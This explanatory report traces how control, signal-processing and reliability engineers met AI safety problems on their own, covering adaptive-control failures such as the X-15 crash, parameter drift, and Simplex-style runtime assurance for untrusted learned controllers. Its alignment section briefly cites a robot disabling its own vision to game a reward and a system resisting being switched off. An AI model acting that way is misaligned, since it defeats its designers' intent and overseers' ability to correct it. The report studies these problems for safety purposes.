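# How engineering fields outside machine learning came to AI safety problems on their own

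## What are the fields, and what counts as independent?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm that their makers did not intend. Most people who work on it today come from machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs from data. Engineers in several other fields ran into some of the same problems, in some cases decades earlier, because they had put learned components into aircraft, telephone lines, pipelines and chemical plants. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data or from adaptation during use, rather than from rules a designer wrote. An autopilot that retunes itself in flight contains a learned component, and a chatbot consists almost entirely of one.

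Most of the cases come from control theory, signal processing, reliability engineering and process systems engineering. These fields overlap, and many engineers have worked in more than one.

### The four engineering fields

Control theory studies how to make a physical system behave as someone wants by measuring it and acting on it. Control engineers call the system the plant, even when it is an aircraft. Their central idea is the feedback loop, which consists of measuring the system, comparing the measurement with the desired result, acting on the system, and repeating. For example, someone who finds the shower too cold turns the tap, feels the water again, and turns the tap again.

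Such a loop can go wrong when corrections are too large or arrive too late. If each turn of the tap changes the temperature by k times the error (the gap between the actual temperature and the one the bather wants), the error after each turn is (1 − k) times the error before. With k = 0.5, a shower that starts 10 degrees too cold is next 5 degrees too cold, then 2.5, and soon comfortable. Any k between 0 and 2 eventually brings the water to the right temperature. With k = 2.5, 10 degrees too cold becomes 15 degrees too hot, then 22.5 degrees too cold, and every correction makes the error larger. Control engineers call this instability. Delay can also cause it, because a bather whose water travels through ten metres of pipe keeps turning the tap before the last correction has reached the shower. Adaptive controllers, which change their own parameters as they run, in effect keep resetting k.

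Failures in control engineering are physical and fast. An unstable controller can shake an aircraft to pieces before the pilot knows what is wrong. The main journals are *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* and *Automatica*.

Signal processing extracts useful information from signals such as speech, radio, radar and medical scans when noise or interference has corrupted them. Its engineers were early users of components that learn. An echo canceller on a telephone line, for instance, keeps adjusting an estimate of the echo and subtracts it from what the caller hears. When it fails, the caller hears a howl and hangs up. In radar, a comparable mistake can mean a missed aircraft or a missile fired at a target that isn't there. The work appears mostly in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* and at ICASSP, the field's big annual conference.

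Reliability engineers estimate how likely something is to keep working for a stated time under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a bearing that lasts for years in a clean factory may fail within a month in a desert. The consequences of failure range from a warranty claim for a washing machine to the evacuation of a town near a nuclear power station. Where the consequences are severe, reliability engineers have to make claims about failures too rare to count in the time available. They publish in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* and *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*. They share the second journal with safety engineers, who look for ways a whole system could do harm.

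Process systems engineering is the least familiar of the four. In *Introduction to PSE*, Manca (2023) gives his students a 1983 definition of the field as a source of methods for deciding how to plan, design, operate and control a chemical process. In practice, that means building a mathematical model of a plant and using it to find the best way to run the plant. A bad decision may only spoil a batch, or it may lead to a disaster like the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, which killed 28 people. The field's main journal is *Computers & Chemical Engineering*, and its European conference is ESCAPE.

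Even chemical companies often do not know process systems engineering by name. *Process systems engineering developments in Europe from an industrial and academic perspective* (Kiss and Grievink, 2020) describes a survey of the Dutch process industry in which 55% of the 24 people who answered the question said the term was unknown in their company. These companies were already doing process design, control and optimisation, but in separate departments. AI researchers were therefore unlikely to come across the field.

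### The alignment community and its problems

The alignment community consists of researchers who study how to make capable AI systems pursue what people intend. Most of this work dates from the 2000s or later. The researchers work at AI companies, universities and non-profits, and publish at machine learning conferences, as preprints and on web forums. Much of their work concerns six problems. The cleaning robot in the examples below comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues.

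- Wrong objectives: the goal that the designer writes down leaves out something people care about. A robot whose only goal is to move a box across the room will knock over a vase that stands in the way.
- Reward hacking: the system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess can disable its own vision.
- Distribution shift: the system meets conditions unlike those it learned from, and may go wrong without any outward sign. Cleaning habits from an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.
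- Unsafe exploration: a system that learns by trial and error tries something nobody should ever try, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Oversight: people cannot check the system's work often enough or well enough. In 2016 the worry was mainly expense, since a robot cannot ask the owner about every object it might throw away. Alignment researchers now also mean systems that act too fast, or are too capable, for a person to judge.
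- Resistance to correction: a system that pursues a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal, because either would leave the goal unmet.

Amodei and colleagues remarked that a gap between what a designer intends and what the system does "arises in almost any engineering discipline". When Olah (2016) introduced their paper to the public in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, he called its problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". That may have been fair for AI research in 2016, but such problems were not minor for control engineers whose adaptive autopilots misbehaved in the 1960s.

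### What "independent" can mean

Alignment researchers had published very little before about 2000, so an engineer who wrote about one of these problems in 1985 cannot have borrowed from them. The cutoff is a little fuzzy because Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who did founding work in both control and signal processing, had warned by 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers had stated badly. Even if that counts as the first alignment paper, it came from the engineering side.

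The remaining questions are whether alignment researchers later drew on the engineers' work, and whether engineers who wrote after the alignment literature existed drew on that literature.

In this report, "independent" means independent of alignment research. The engineers borrowed freely from machine learning and from AI in general. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) cites chemical engineers who were writing about expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, in the mid-1980s. Neural networks followed soon after. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) cites a 1992 paper in the *AIChE Journal*, a chemical engineering journal, in which Psichogios and Ungar combined a neural network with equations from first principles. The reviews of machine learning that *Generative AI and Process Systems Engineering* (2024) cites appeared largely in the field's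 own journals. The neural networks that process engineers worry about came from machine learning, so whether a field is independent depends on where the worry came from.

Three tests help with that: the date of the work, its reference list, and the practical failure that prompted it.

Date is the easiest test of independence and the only one that can settle the question alone, but it can only rule borrowing out. It can show that an engineer in 1985 did not borrow from alignment research, but only that an engineer in 2020 could have.

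Reference lists fill part of that gap, but they can mislead in both directions. Authors sometimes cite papers they took nothing from, out of courtesy or because a reviewer asked them to. They also use ideas without citing them, often because they learned the idea from a person, such as a new employee. Kiss and Grievink say that in their field, companies take up academic research more effectively by hiring PhD students than by reading the papers.

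The third test is whether engineers took up the problem because of a failure in their own systems, such as a controller diverging in flight or a plant repeatedly settling at an unprofitable operating point. Evidence of this is harder to fake than a reference list, though not impossible, since people write their introductions last and tidy up their motives. Later work should count as independent only if it passes both the second and third tests.

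### Merton on multiple discovery

The American sociologist of science Robert Merton set out a theory of independent discovery in a 1961 paper, "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery". A multiple is a discovery that two or more people make without knowing of each other's work, whether at almost the same time or many years apart. If only one person makes the discovery, it is a singleton. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would mean that singletons are the ones that need explaining. Most people assume the opposite, that singletons are normal and multiples are coincidences. One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century physicist and chemist. Many of Cavendish's results were lost to view after his death, and other people rediscovered them.

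Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem, either because society needs an answer or because developments within the science have led them to it. He added that this theory was itself a multiple discovery, since people had been rediscovering it for centuries.

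Engineers and alignment researchers fit these conditions fairly well. Both groups had learning algorithms available and reason to think hard about systems that did things nobody had asked for. If Merton is right, we should expect them to have come up with some of the same ideas.

He did not think the repetition was necessarily wasteful, either. A published finding can go unnoticed until someone rediscovers it, and a result that turns up several times is more likely to be noticed. He also conceded that scientists have sometimes made the same error independently. Agreement between two fields is therefore some evidence that an idea is right, but well short of proof.

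It is harder to say when two discoveries are the same. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) gives a clear case and a doubtful one. The Bernoulli numbers, a particular sequence of fractions, appeared in a posthumous book by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. The sequence is so specific that the two men undoubtedly found the same thing. The case of energy conservation is less clear. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that its supposed co-discoverers had each found some of the pieces from which others soon put the theory together. A similarity between an engineering method and an alignment concept could be of either kind, and we can only tell which by comparing the details.

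Merton worked from 264 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested his ideas with citation data on more than 40 million journal articles. They identified 12,564 influential papers that later authors tended to cite in place of the older work those papers had built on. When several of these displaced the same older paper, the researchers counted them as one multiple discovery. The results support Merton's main claim that breakthroughs come in multiples. But his mathematics treated discoveries as independent chance events, which would make large groups of co-discoverers very rare, and Li and colleagues found them to be considerably more common.

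This method would find very little for engineers and alignment researchers, though, because it can only group papers that share a most-cited ancestor, and two fields that developed from different literatures may have no such paper in common.

### Swanson on literatures that never meet

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, studied a different situation, in which two groups of researchers each hold half of an answer. He introduced the idea in 1986, and Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, later defined it exactly. Two literatures are noninteractive if neither cites the other and no third paper has ever cited them together. They are complementary if someone who read both could learn something that neither contains alone. Suppose one literature shows that A affects B, and the other that B affects C. The link from A to C can then be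 inferred from published work, but quite possibly nobody has noticed it.

Swanson's first case was about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which small blood vessels, usually in the fingers, spasm in the cold. Nutrition researchers had found that a fatty acid in fish oil makes blood less viscous. Other researchers had reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud patients. Swanson, who was not a doctor, combined these findings with several similar links and proposed that fish oil might help.

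Two years later, doctors at Albany Medical College reported a trial in 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that some patients took twelve fish-oil capsules a day and the others took olive oil, and that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who had which. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, quotes the doctors' conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The trial was small and the conclusion cautious, but it supported Swanson's prediction. We cannot tell from the dates whether the doctors got the idea from Swanson or had it themselves, and the same problem arises with engineers who wrote after 2000.

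Swanson and Smalheiser were careful about what missing citations can prove, because a search of the printed record can show whether anyone has published a connection but not whether someone noticed it without publishing it.

By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven cases, two of which do not fit the definition. Medical researchers had already linked both the drug indomethacin and oestrogen to Alzheimer's disease, so the literatures did interact. Swanson and Smalheiser still found specific connections that apparently nobody had published, including a reason to think that indomethacin could make some patients' thinking worse. Engineers and alignment researchers might likewise cite each other occasionally and still miss a method that would have helped. Counting citations between the fields will not reveal this, so someone has to trace the particular method and check whether it reached the other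 field.

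## What went wrong when controllers kept learning?

Aircraft designers were among the first engineers to let a machine adjust its own settings while someone's life depended on it. The same movement of a tail surface can turn an aircraft sharply in dense air but barely turn it in thin air, so fixed controller settings suit only part of a flight. Adaptive control grew out of designers' attempts to solve this problem in the 1950s.

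### How an adaptive controller learns

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe the standard design, model-reference adaptive control. It goes roughly like this:

1. The designer writes a reference model, a few equations for how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot's stick.
2. The designer picks a form of controller with adjustable parameters, and checks that some setting of them would make the aircraft match the model. Nobody has to know what that setting is.
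3. In flight, the controller measures the error, which is the gap between what the aircraft does and what the model would do.
4. An update rule changes the parameters in the direction that should shrink the error. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat for as long as the system runs.

The earliest well-known update rule came from MIT in 1958. For a parameter θ and an error e, it sets the rate of change of θ to −γ × e × (∂e/∂θ), where γ controls the speed of learning. If the error is positive and raising θ would increase it, the rule lowers θ. This is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that Bernard Widrow and others were using it for pattern recognition at about the same time.

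The MIT rule could go unstable when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. From the 1960s, theorists therefore derived update rules from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. If they could show that this quantity never rose, they knew the error and the parameters would stay within limits. By about 1980 they had proofs of this kind for a wide range of adaptive controllers.

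### The X-15

The most famous adaptive controller, Minneapolis-Honeywell's "self-adaptive" MH-96, flew before those proofs existed. One of the three X-15s carried it. The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, and it reached 6.7 times the speed of sound and altitudes above 350,000 feet.

The MH-96 had a reference model, but it adapted only one number for each axis of motion, the gain, which does the same job as k in the shower example. To make the aircraft follow the model closely, the MH-96 raised the gain until the control surfaces began to quiver at the edge of instability. A circuit called the gain changer measured the quiver and lowered the gain whenever it grew past a preset size.

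Pilots liked the X-15's adaptive control system. An appendix to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) says it left them time to check their instruments and even for "sightseeing". But the gain was off its target most of the time, usually without the pilot noticing. The system set the gain by monitoring a small quiver in the controls, and when the aircraft was hardly moving, slack in the control linkage absorbed that quiver. The gain then drifted above its safe value, and the controls shook briefly once the motion was large enough to take up the slack. Engineers largely fixed this problem, but not a related one in which a large command saturated the electronics and suppressed the quiver, causing the gain changer to raise the gain well past the safe limit.

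On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up for its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, while ground control kept telling him he was on course. The nose drifted to the right. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin, and half a minute later he came out of it into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. Within another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up, and Adams died.

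Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. The electrical fault came first, and Barshi and colleagues think that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. They also conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96 controller. According to a NASA article (2015), engineers had considered the oscillation harmless when they looked at the control system by itself.

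Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked how a modern adaptive controller would have coped. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes a simulation in which one combined pitch-and-roll surface suddenly loses 80% of its effect. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, fell into a spinning dive and developed the oscillation. A newer controller, designed to account for how far the surfaces could move, recovered from the same failure. The 2008 paper's conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller is too strong. The 80% loss stood in for an electrical fault that also gave Adams bad instrument readings, and the simulation did not reproduce his recovery from the spin.

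### A gain that never stops growing

A small example shows why better hardware and a stability proof don't solve the problem, even though slack and saturation are hardware faults.

Suppose a controller should hold an error x at zero. Without control, the error grows, and a constant disturbance that the designer forgot, such as a steady crosswind, adds to it. The plant is x' = x + u + 1, where x' is the rate of change of x, u is the control action and 1 is the crosswind. The controller applies u = −kx and updates the gain k by the rule k' = x², so k rises whenever x is not zero.

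Without the crosswind, this works because (k − 1)² + x² stays constant, so neither k nor x can grow without limit. Starting from k = 2 and x = 1, the error shrinks to zero and k settles at about 2.4. The crosswind makes the same quantity grow at a rate of 2x, so the proof no longer holds.

Instead, the gain grows slowly. With the gain above 1, the error settles near 1/(k − 1), so the update rule becomes k' = 1/(k − 1)². After the start, this gives (k − 1)³ ≈ 1 + 3t. At t = 100 the gain is about 7.7 and the error about 0.15, and at t = 1,000 they are about 15.4 and 0.07. Anyone who watches only the error will think the controller keeps improving.

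Now suppose that the actuator, the part that carries out the command, responds with two short lags of 0.1 time units each. The designer left them out of the model because they hardly matter at low gain. With the lags included, the loop's behaviour depends on the equation 0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, the loop is stable only while 0.19 × 0.8 is larger than 0.01(k − 1), so k must stay below 16.2. The gain reaches that limit near t = 1,170, when the error is the smallest it has ever been. From then on, any small oscillation grows. The update rule cannot lower the gain, because x² is never negative, and the oscillation makes the gain rise faster.

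### The Rohrs counterexamples

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, showed that the field's newly proven algorithms had this problem. The journal version is *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985). Unmodelled dynamics are the fast behaviours a designer leaves out of the equations, such as slight bending or an actuator's lag. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree (roughly the number of integrations between the control input and the measured output), but no designer knows a real plant that well at high frequencies.

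Rohrs and colleagues took a simple plant with one slow lag and added a pair of fast, heavily damped modes that the controller's design ignored. They tested the system in two ways. First they gave it a command that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the total lag is half a cycle and corrections reinforce the error they are meant to reduce. The system went unstable within 20 time units. A slightly larger oscillation at half that frequency did no visible harm.

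Then they held the command constant and added a small oscillating disturbance to the output. The output seemed to settle, but one of the gains drifted for hundreds of time units until the loop became unstable. (The Routh–Hurwitz test puts the limit for a fixed gain in this plant at about 17.) A constant disturbance had the same effect but took longer. Making the disturbance smaller only delayed the failure, since the time to failure grew with the inverse square of the disturbance's size. Likewise, halving the crosswind in the worked example moves the failure from t = 1,170 to about t = 4,680.

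Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use these algorithms only where they could guarantee stability some other way, perhaps by switching to a trusted backup controller.

Directly after the paper, the journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in the field. He accepted the simulations but disputed the explanation. He argued that the problem came from having the controller learn two parameters from a constant command, which carries enough information for only one. According to him, the parameters do not drift if the command is a slow, strong oscillation. Where nobody can choose the command, he suggested monitoring how informative the signals are and, when they are poor, either adding a small test signal or switching the adaptation off. He summed this up as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data", and several working systems already did something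 similar.

Rohrs and colleagues had a partial answer. The oscillating command that made their first system fail was informative by the usual definition, so a command must also supply its information at frequencies where the model is accurate. They seem to have been right about the published theory, and Åström seems to have been right about why practical systems had mostly survived. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems as a problem that stayed open long after the early 1980s, and offers a solution for linear plants whose internal state the controller can measure in full.

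### Persistent excitation and bursting

Control engineers call Åström's condition persistent excitation. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) defines it formally. Let φ(t) be the vector of signals that the learner multiplies by its parameters. Then φ is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that the integral of φφᵀ over every time window of length T is at least αI, where I is the identity matrix. This means the signals must vary enough in every window to test every combination of the parameters.

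Suppose a learner fits y = a + bu to data in which u has stayed at 2 and y at 10. Every pair of values on the line a + 2b = 10 fits perfectly, including a = 10 with b = 0, a = 0 with b = 5, and a = −990 with b = 500. The data don't favour one pair over another, and a little noise can push the estimates along this line indefinitely without making the fit any worse. When u moves to 3, these three pairs predict y values of 10, 15 and 510.

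In a feedback loop, parameter drift can cause bursting. During quiet operation, the parameters wander while the error stays small. Eventually they reach values that make the loop unstable, and it starts to oscillate. With many update rules, the oscillation provides enough information to move the parameters quickly back to sensible values. The loop calms down, and the drift starts again. Brian Anderson described this cycle in a 1985 paper in *Automatica*. A long calm spell is therefore poor evidence that an adaptive system is healthy, because the parameters may be drifting toward the next burst.

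### Three ways to stop the drift

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the field's solutions into those that rely on persistent excitation and those that change the update rule. Three changes to the update rule became standard, and all three work on the example above.

| Remedy | Change to the rule | Gain settles near | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | k stops changing while the error is below 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 |
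| Leakage (sigma-modification) | k' = x² − 0.01k | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| Parameter bound | k may not exceed 10 | 10 | 0.11 |

All three remedies keep the controller stable, but they leave a larger error than the drifting controller had just before it failed. Each also has other drawbacks.

A dead zone depends on a good guess about the disturbance. If the crosswind is 4 instead of 1, the error stays above 0.2 until k reaches 21, past the limit of 16.2.

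Leakage handles that crosswind better, and k settles at about 12.4. But if the crosswind stops altogether, the error vanishes and the leak slowly lowers the gain. After about 170 time units, k falls below 1, the minimum this plant needs to be stable. The error then grows and can reach almost 1 before the update rule restores the gain. Leakage can thus cause the bursts it was supposed to prevent. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (2025) cites a paper devoted to this effect.

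To set a parameter bound, the designer has to know which values are safe. If the actuator's two lags were 0.2 each, the loop would go unstable at k = 6.4, and a bound of 10 would not prevent it. When the designer does know the safe values, bounds can give strong guarantees. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth bound to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics, again for linear plants with a fully measured state. But once the gain reaches its bound and stays there, the system has stopped learning and is an ordinary fixed controller.

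### Telephone lines

Signal processing engineers had the same trouble with the least-mean-squares (LMS) filter, which Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. An LMS filter predicts a signal as a weighted sum of recent inputs. After each prediction, it changes every weight by the product of a small step size, the error, and the matching input.

The weights of an adaptive filter can grow without limit even when every signal stays small. William Sethares and colleagues analysed this in a 1986 paper on parameter drift in LMS filters. Suppose a filter has one weight and a step size of 0.5, and its input fades in proportion to 1/√t while a constant offset v remains in the measurement. The error in the weight then grows as roughly 0.5v√t. After 10,000 steps it is 50v, although the prediction has never been off by more than about v. When the input returns to full strength, the prediction is off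 by 50v. Engineers at Bell Labs had already seen drift in modems by 1982, where slightly biased rounding in the digital arithmetic was enough to cause it. They fixed it with leakage, which pulls the weights slightly toward zero at each step.

Telephone echo cancellers also burst. A long-distance call produces an echo where the line joins the local network, and the canceller learns a model of that echo from the distant caller's speech. Any echo it fails to cancel travels back down the line, and some may be echoed again at the other end, which puts the canceller inside a feedback loop. With a poor training signal, such as a steady tone, the canceller's weights can drift until the loop howls. The howl then retrains the canceller, which quiets the line again.

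Sethares, Richard Johnson and Charles Rohrs described this in 1989. This is the same Rohrs, and by 1985 he was working partly for Tellabs, a telephone equipment company. Because some of the same people worked on bursting in both control and signal processing, the two fields should not be counted as having discovered it independently.

Echo cancellers also need protection against double-talk, which happens when both people speak at once. The canceller's error then contains the local speaker's voice, and LMS adjusts the weights as if that voice were leftover echo, which can ruin a good model in a fraction of a second. The usual defence is a double-talk detector. The Geigel detector, a classic version from the 1970s, uses the fact that an echo normally comes back at no more than half the strength of the original. If the returning signal is stronger than half the recent peak from the distant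 caller, the detector treats it as local speech. The canceller then freezes its weights for a short time and keeps subtracting echo with the model it already has.

This implements Åström's rule in a few lines of code, but it can fail in two ways. A detector that reacts too late lets speech corrupt the filter's model, and one that reacts too readily stops the filter from adapting to a real change in the line. If the new echo is more than half as strong as the original signal, the Geigel detector classifies it as speech and can keep the filter frozen on an outdated model. Distinguishing a change in the system from a disturbance is a separate statistical problem.

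### Safe exploration and continual learning

AI researchers who work on safe exploration face the choice Åström described between adding a test signal and leaving the system alone. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control in 1960. When the system's behavior is unknown, the controller has to probe it to learn, but has to be cautious to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov identify this with what machine learning calls exploration and exploitation. The engineers' results show that a learner that never probes may not be safe either.

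Continual learning, in which a neural network keeps training on new data, is an even closer parallel. Such networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, because nothing in the new data preserves the old ones. One remedy is to mix old examples back in, which amounts to supplying the missing excitation. Another is to penalise changes to the weights that earlier tasks relied on. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on long sequences of tasks gradually became worse at learning anything new, while their weights grew. Pulling the weights towards zero, which control engineers call leakage, helped.

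The comparison with large neural networks has limits. The engineers' proofs cover a few parameters in equations of known form, and they usually assume that a correct setting exists. A large network has billions of weights, very many settings that work equally well, and no reference model that specifies its correct behavior. No stream of data could excite every direction in the space of weights, and it is unclear which directions matter. Many networks also have fixed weights while in use, so they cannot drift, but a developer who keeps retraining on users' reactions restores the feedback loop on a slower timescale.

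A larger difference is in what counts as failure. Adaptive control theory guarantees that signals stay within limits, which is most of what an autopilot needs. But that guarantee isn't enough for the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which can move stably and still put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

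## How can an untrusted controller be used safely?

Rohrs and his colleagues had suggested keeping a trusted backup controller ready in case an adaptive one failed. In the 1990s a group around the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh built a general design on that principle to make software upgrades safer. Factories and armed forces were running outdated control software because a faulty new version could wreck the equipment it controlled. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described how to install a new version while the system keeps running, and applied the method to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Given its date and motive, this work was independent of alignment research.

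In 1998, the untrusted controller was ordinary code that might contain bugs. A neural network can replace it because the design assumes nothing about how the untrusted controller behaves.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a backup controller that performs less well but is proven to keep the plant safe. A decision module checks the advanced controller's commands before they reach the plant and switches to the backup when a command could make the plant unsafe.

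Sha (2001) coined the slogan for this idea, "using simplicity to control complexity", in an article that questioned the common belief that diverse versions of a program make a system robust. For example, suppose a computer has a fast new sorting program that nobody has checked and a slow textbook one that everyone trusts. Checking that a list is in order takes a single pass, so the computer can run the new program, check that the result is in order and that no items are missing, and use the old program if the result is wrong or late. In a physical plant, the check has to come before any damage is done, because a crash can't be undone.

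The safety proof depends on two sets of states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit at that moment. The recoverable states are a subset of these. If the backup controller takes over in a recoverable state, the plant stays in recoverable states from then on. Engineers then have to prove three things:

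- The plant starts in a recoverable state.
- The backup controller never takes it from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one.
- The decision module lets a command through only if the plant will still be recoverable at the next check. A common way to ensure this is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the plant can move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the plant leaves the smaller set.

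Safety follows by induction, because every step starts and ends in a recoverable state. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller behaves, so it still holds if that controller gives absurd commands, crashes, or changes completely halfway through a run.

Engineers who pair an untrusted controller with a backup still have to trust the computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, and a fault in the operating system can stop both. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti and colleagues addressed this by dividing one computer into two isolated domains, so that activity in one could not easily delay or corrupt the other. They tested the design on a rotating pendulum and a small rover, and the backup prevented faults that the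 learned component would have caused.

An early demonstration also used a pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a moving cart. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, explains that the demonstration's designers calculated two ranges of angles and cart positions, one inside the other. The advanced controller operated the cart within the inner range, and the backup took over outside it, early enough to keep the rod upright. Developers could upload untested controllers during operation without worrying that the rod would fall.

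### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is 30 m from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8), or 25 m at this speed, so it has 5 m to spare. A learned controller keeps commanding 2 m/s² of acceleration, and the decision module checks the command every 0.1 s.

The first step would take the car 2.01 m forward and raise its speed to 20.2 m/s. The car would then be 27.99 m from the wall and need 25.50 m to stop, so the decision module allows the step. After another such step, the car would be 25.96 m from the wall but need 26.01 m to stop. The decision module blocks that step, and the backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

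Full braking reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount, so the spare distance stays at 2.49 m. But the car is now slower, so the next request just fits within that distance.

| Step | Distance the request would leave | Stopping distance it would need | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.99 m | 25.50 m | accelerates |
| 2 | 25.96 m | 26.01 m | brakes |
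| 3 | 24.06 m | 24.01 m | accelerates |
| 4 | 22.09 m | 24.50 m | brakes |

From step 4 the car brakes all the way to a standstill and stops 5 cm from the wall, 2.75 seconds after the start.

Passengers would be safe but uncomfortable if control switched rapidly between the untrusted controller and its backup. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this chatter and note that it also wears out actuators. One remedy is to latch the backup, so that it stays in control until the system meets a separate release condition. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, the decision module returns control to the untrusted controller only once the system is safe and stable.

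### How engineers find the safe set

The car's safe set has a simple formula because two numbers, distance and speed, describe its state. For most plants, engineers need reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach given its dynamics and actuator limits. They can start from the collision states and work backwards, marking every state from which no available command avoids a collision. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set.

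The computation this requires grows quickly with the number of variables. A standard method solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at every point of a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the car, which has two variables, needs 10,000 points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion.

Engineers can use a smaller set that is easier to prove safe. They can define it with a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity from adaptive control. If the backup controller never lets that quantity rise, a plant that starts below a given level stays below it. But this set may be much smaller than it could be, in which case the backup sometimes takes over unnecessarily.

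Engineers can also avoid calculating the whole set of safe states. At each check, the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the state that the proposed command would lead to. The command is safe if the simulated system stays within its limits and ends up somewhere it can remain indefinitely. For example, a car can park, an aeroplane can fly in circles and a spacecraft can stay in a suitable orbit. Each check takes one simulation instead of a calculation over a trillion grid points, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer.

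Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that with such checks, even the backup controller does not have to be proved safe in advance. The backup controller proposes a plan at every step, and the computer saves the most recent plan that passed. If a new plan fails, the plant follows the saved one. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s, and the design provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

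### Control barrier functions

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it. A safety filter can instead change the command by just enough to keep the plant safe.

To build one, engineers choose a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/16, where d is the distance to the wall. The plant can never leave the set if h never falls when it is at zero. A rule that applies only exactly at the edge is not much use to a computer that checks at intervals, so the filter applies a stronger one everywhere in the set:

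dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and α(h) is often just a constant c times h. The rule lets h fall quickly when the plant is far from the edge, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge. If there is always an available command that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function.

The filter then chooses the command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² among the commands that satisfy the inequality, where u_des is the command the learner proposed. For many vehicles and robots this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve many times a second. If the learner's command is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

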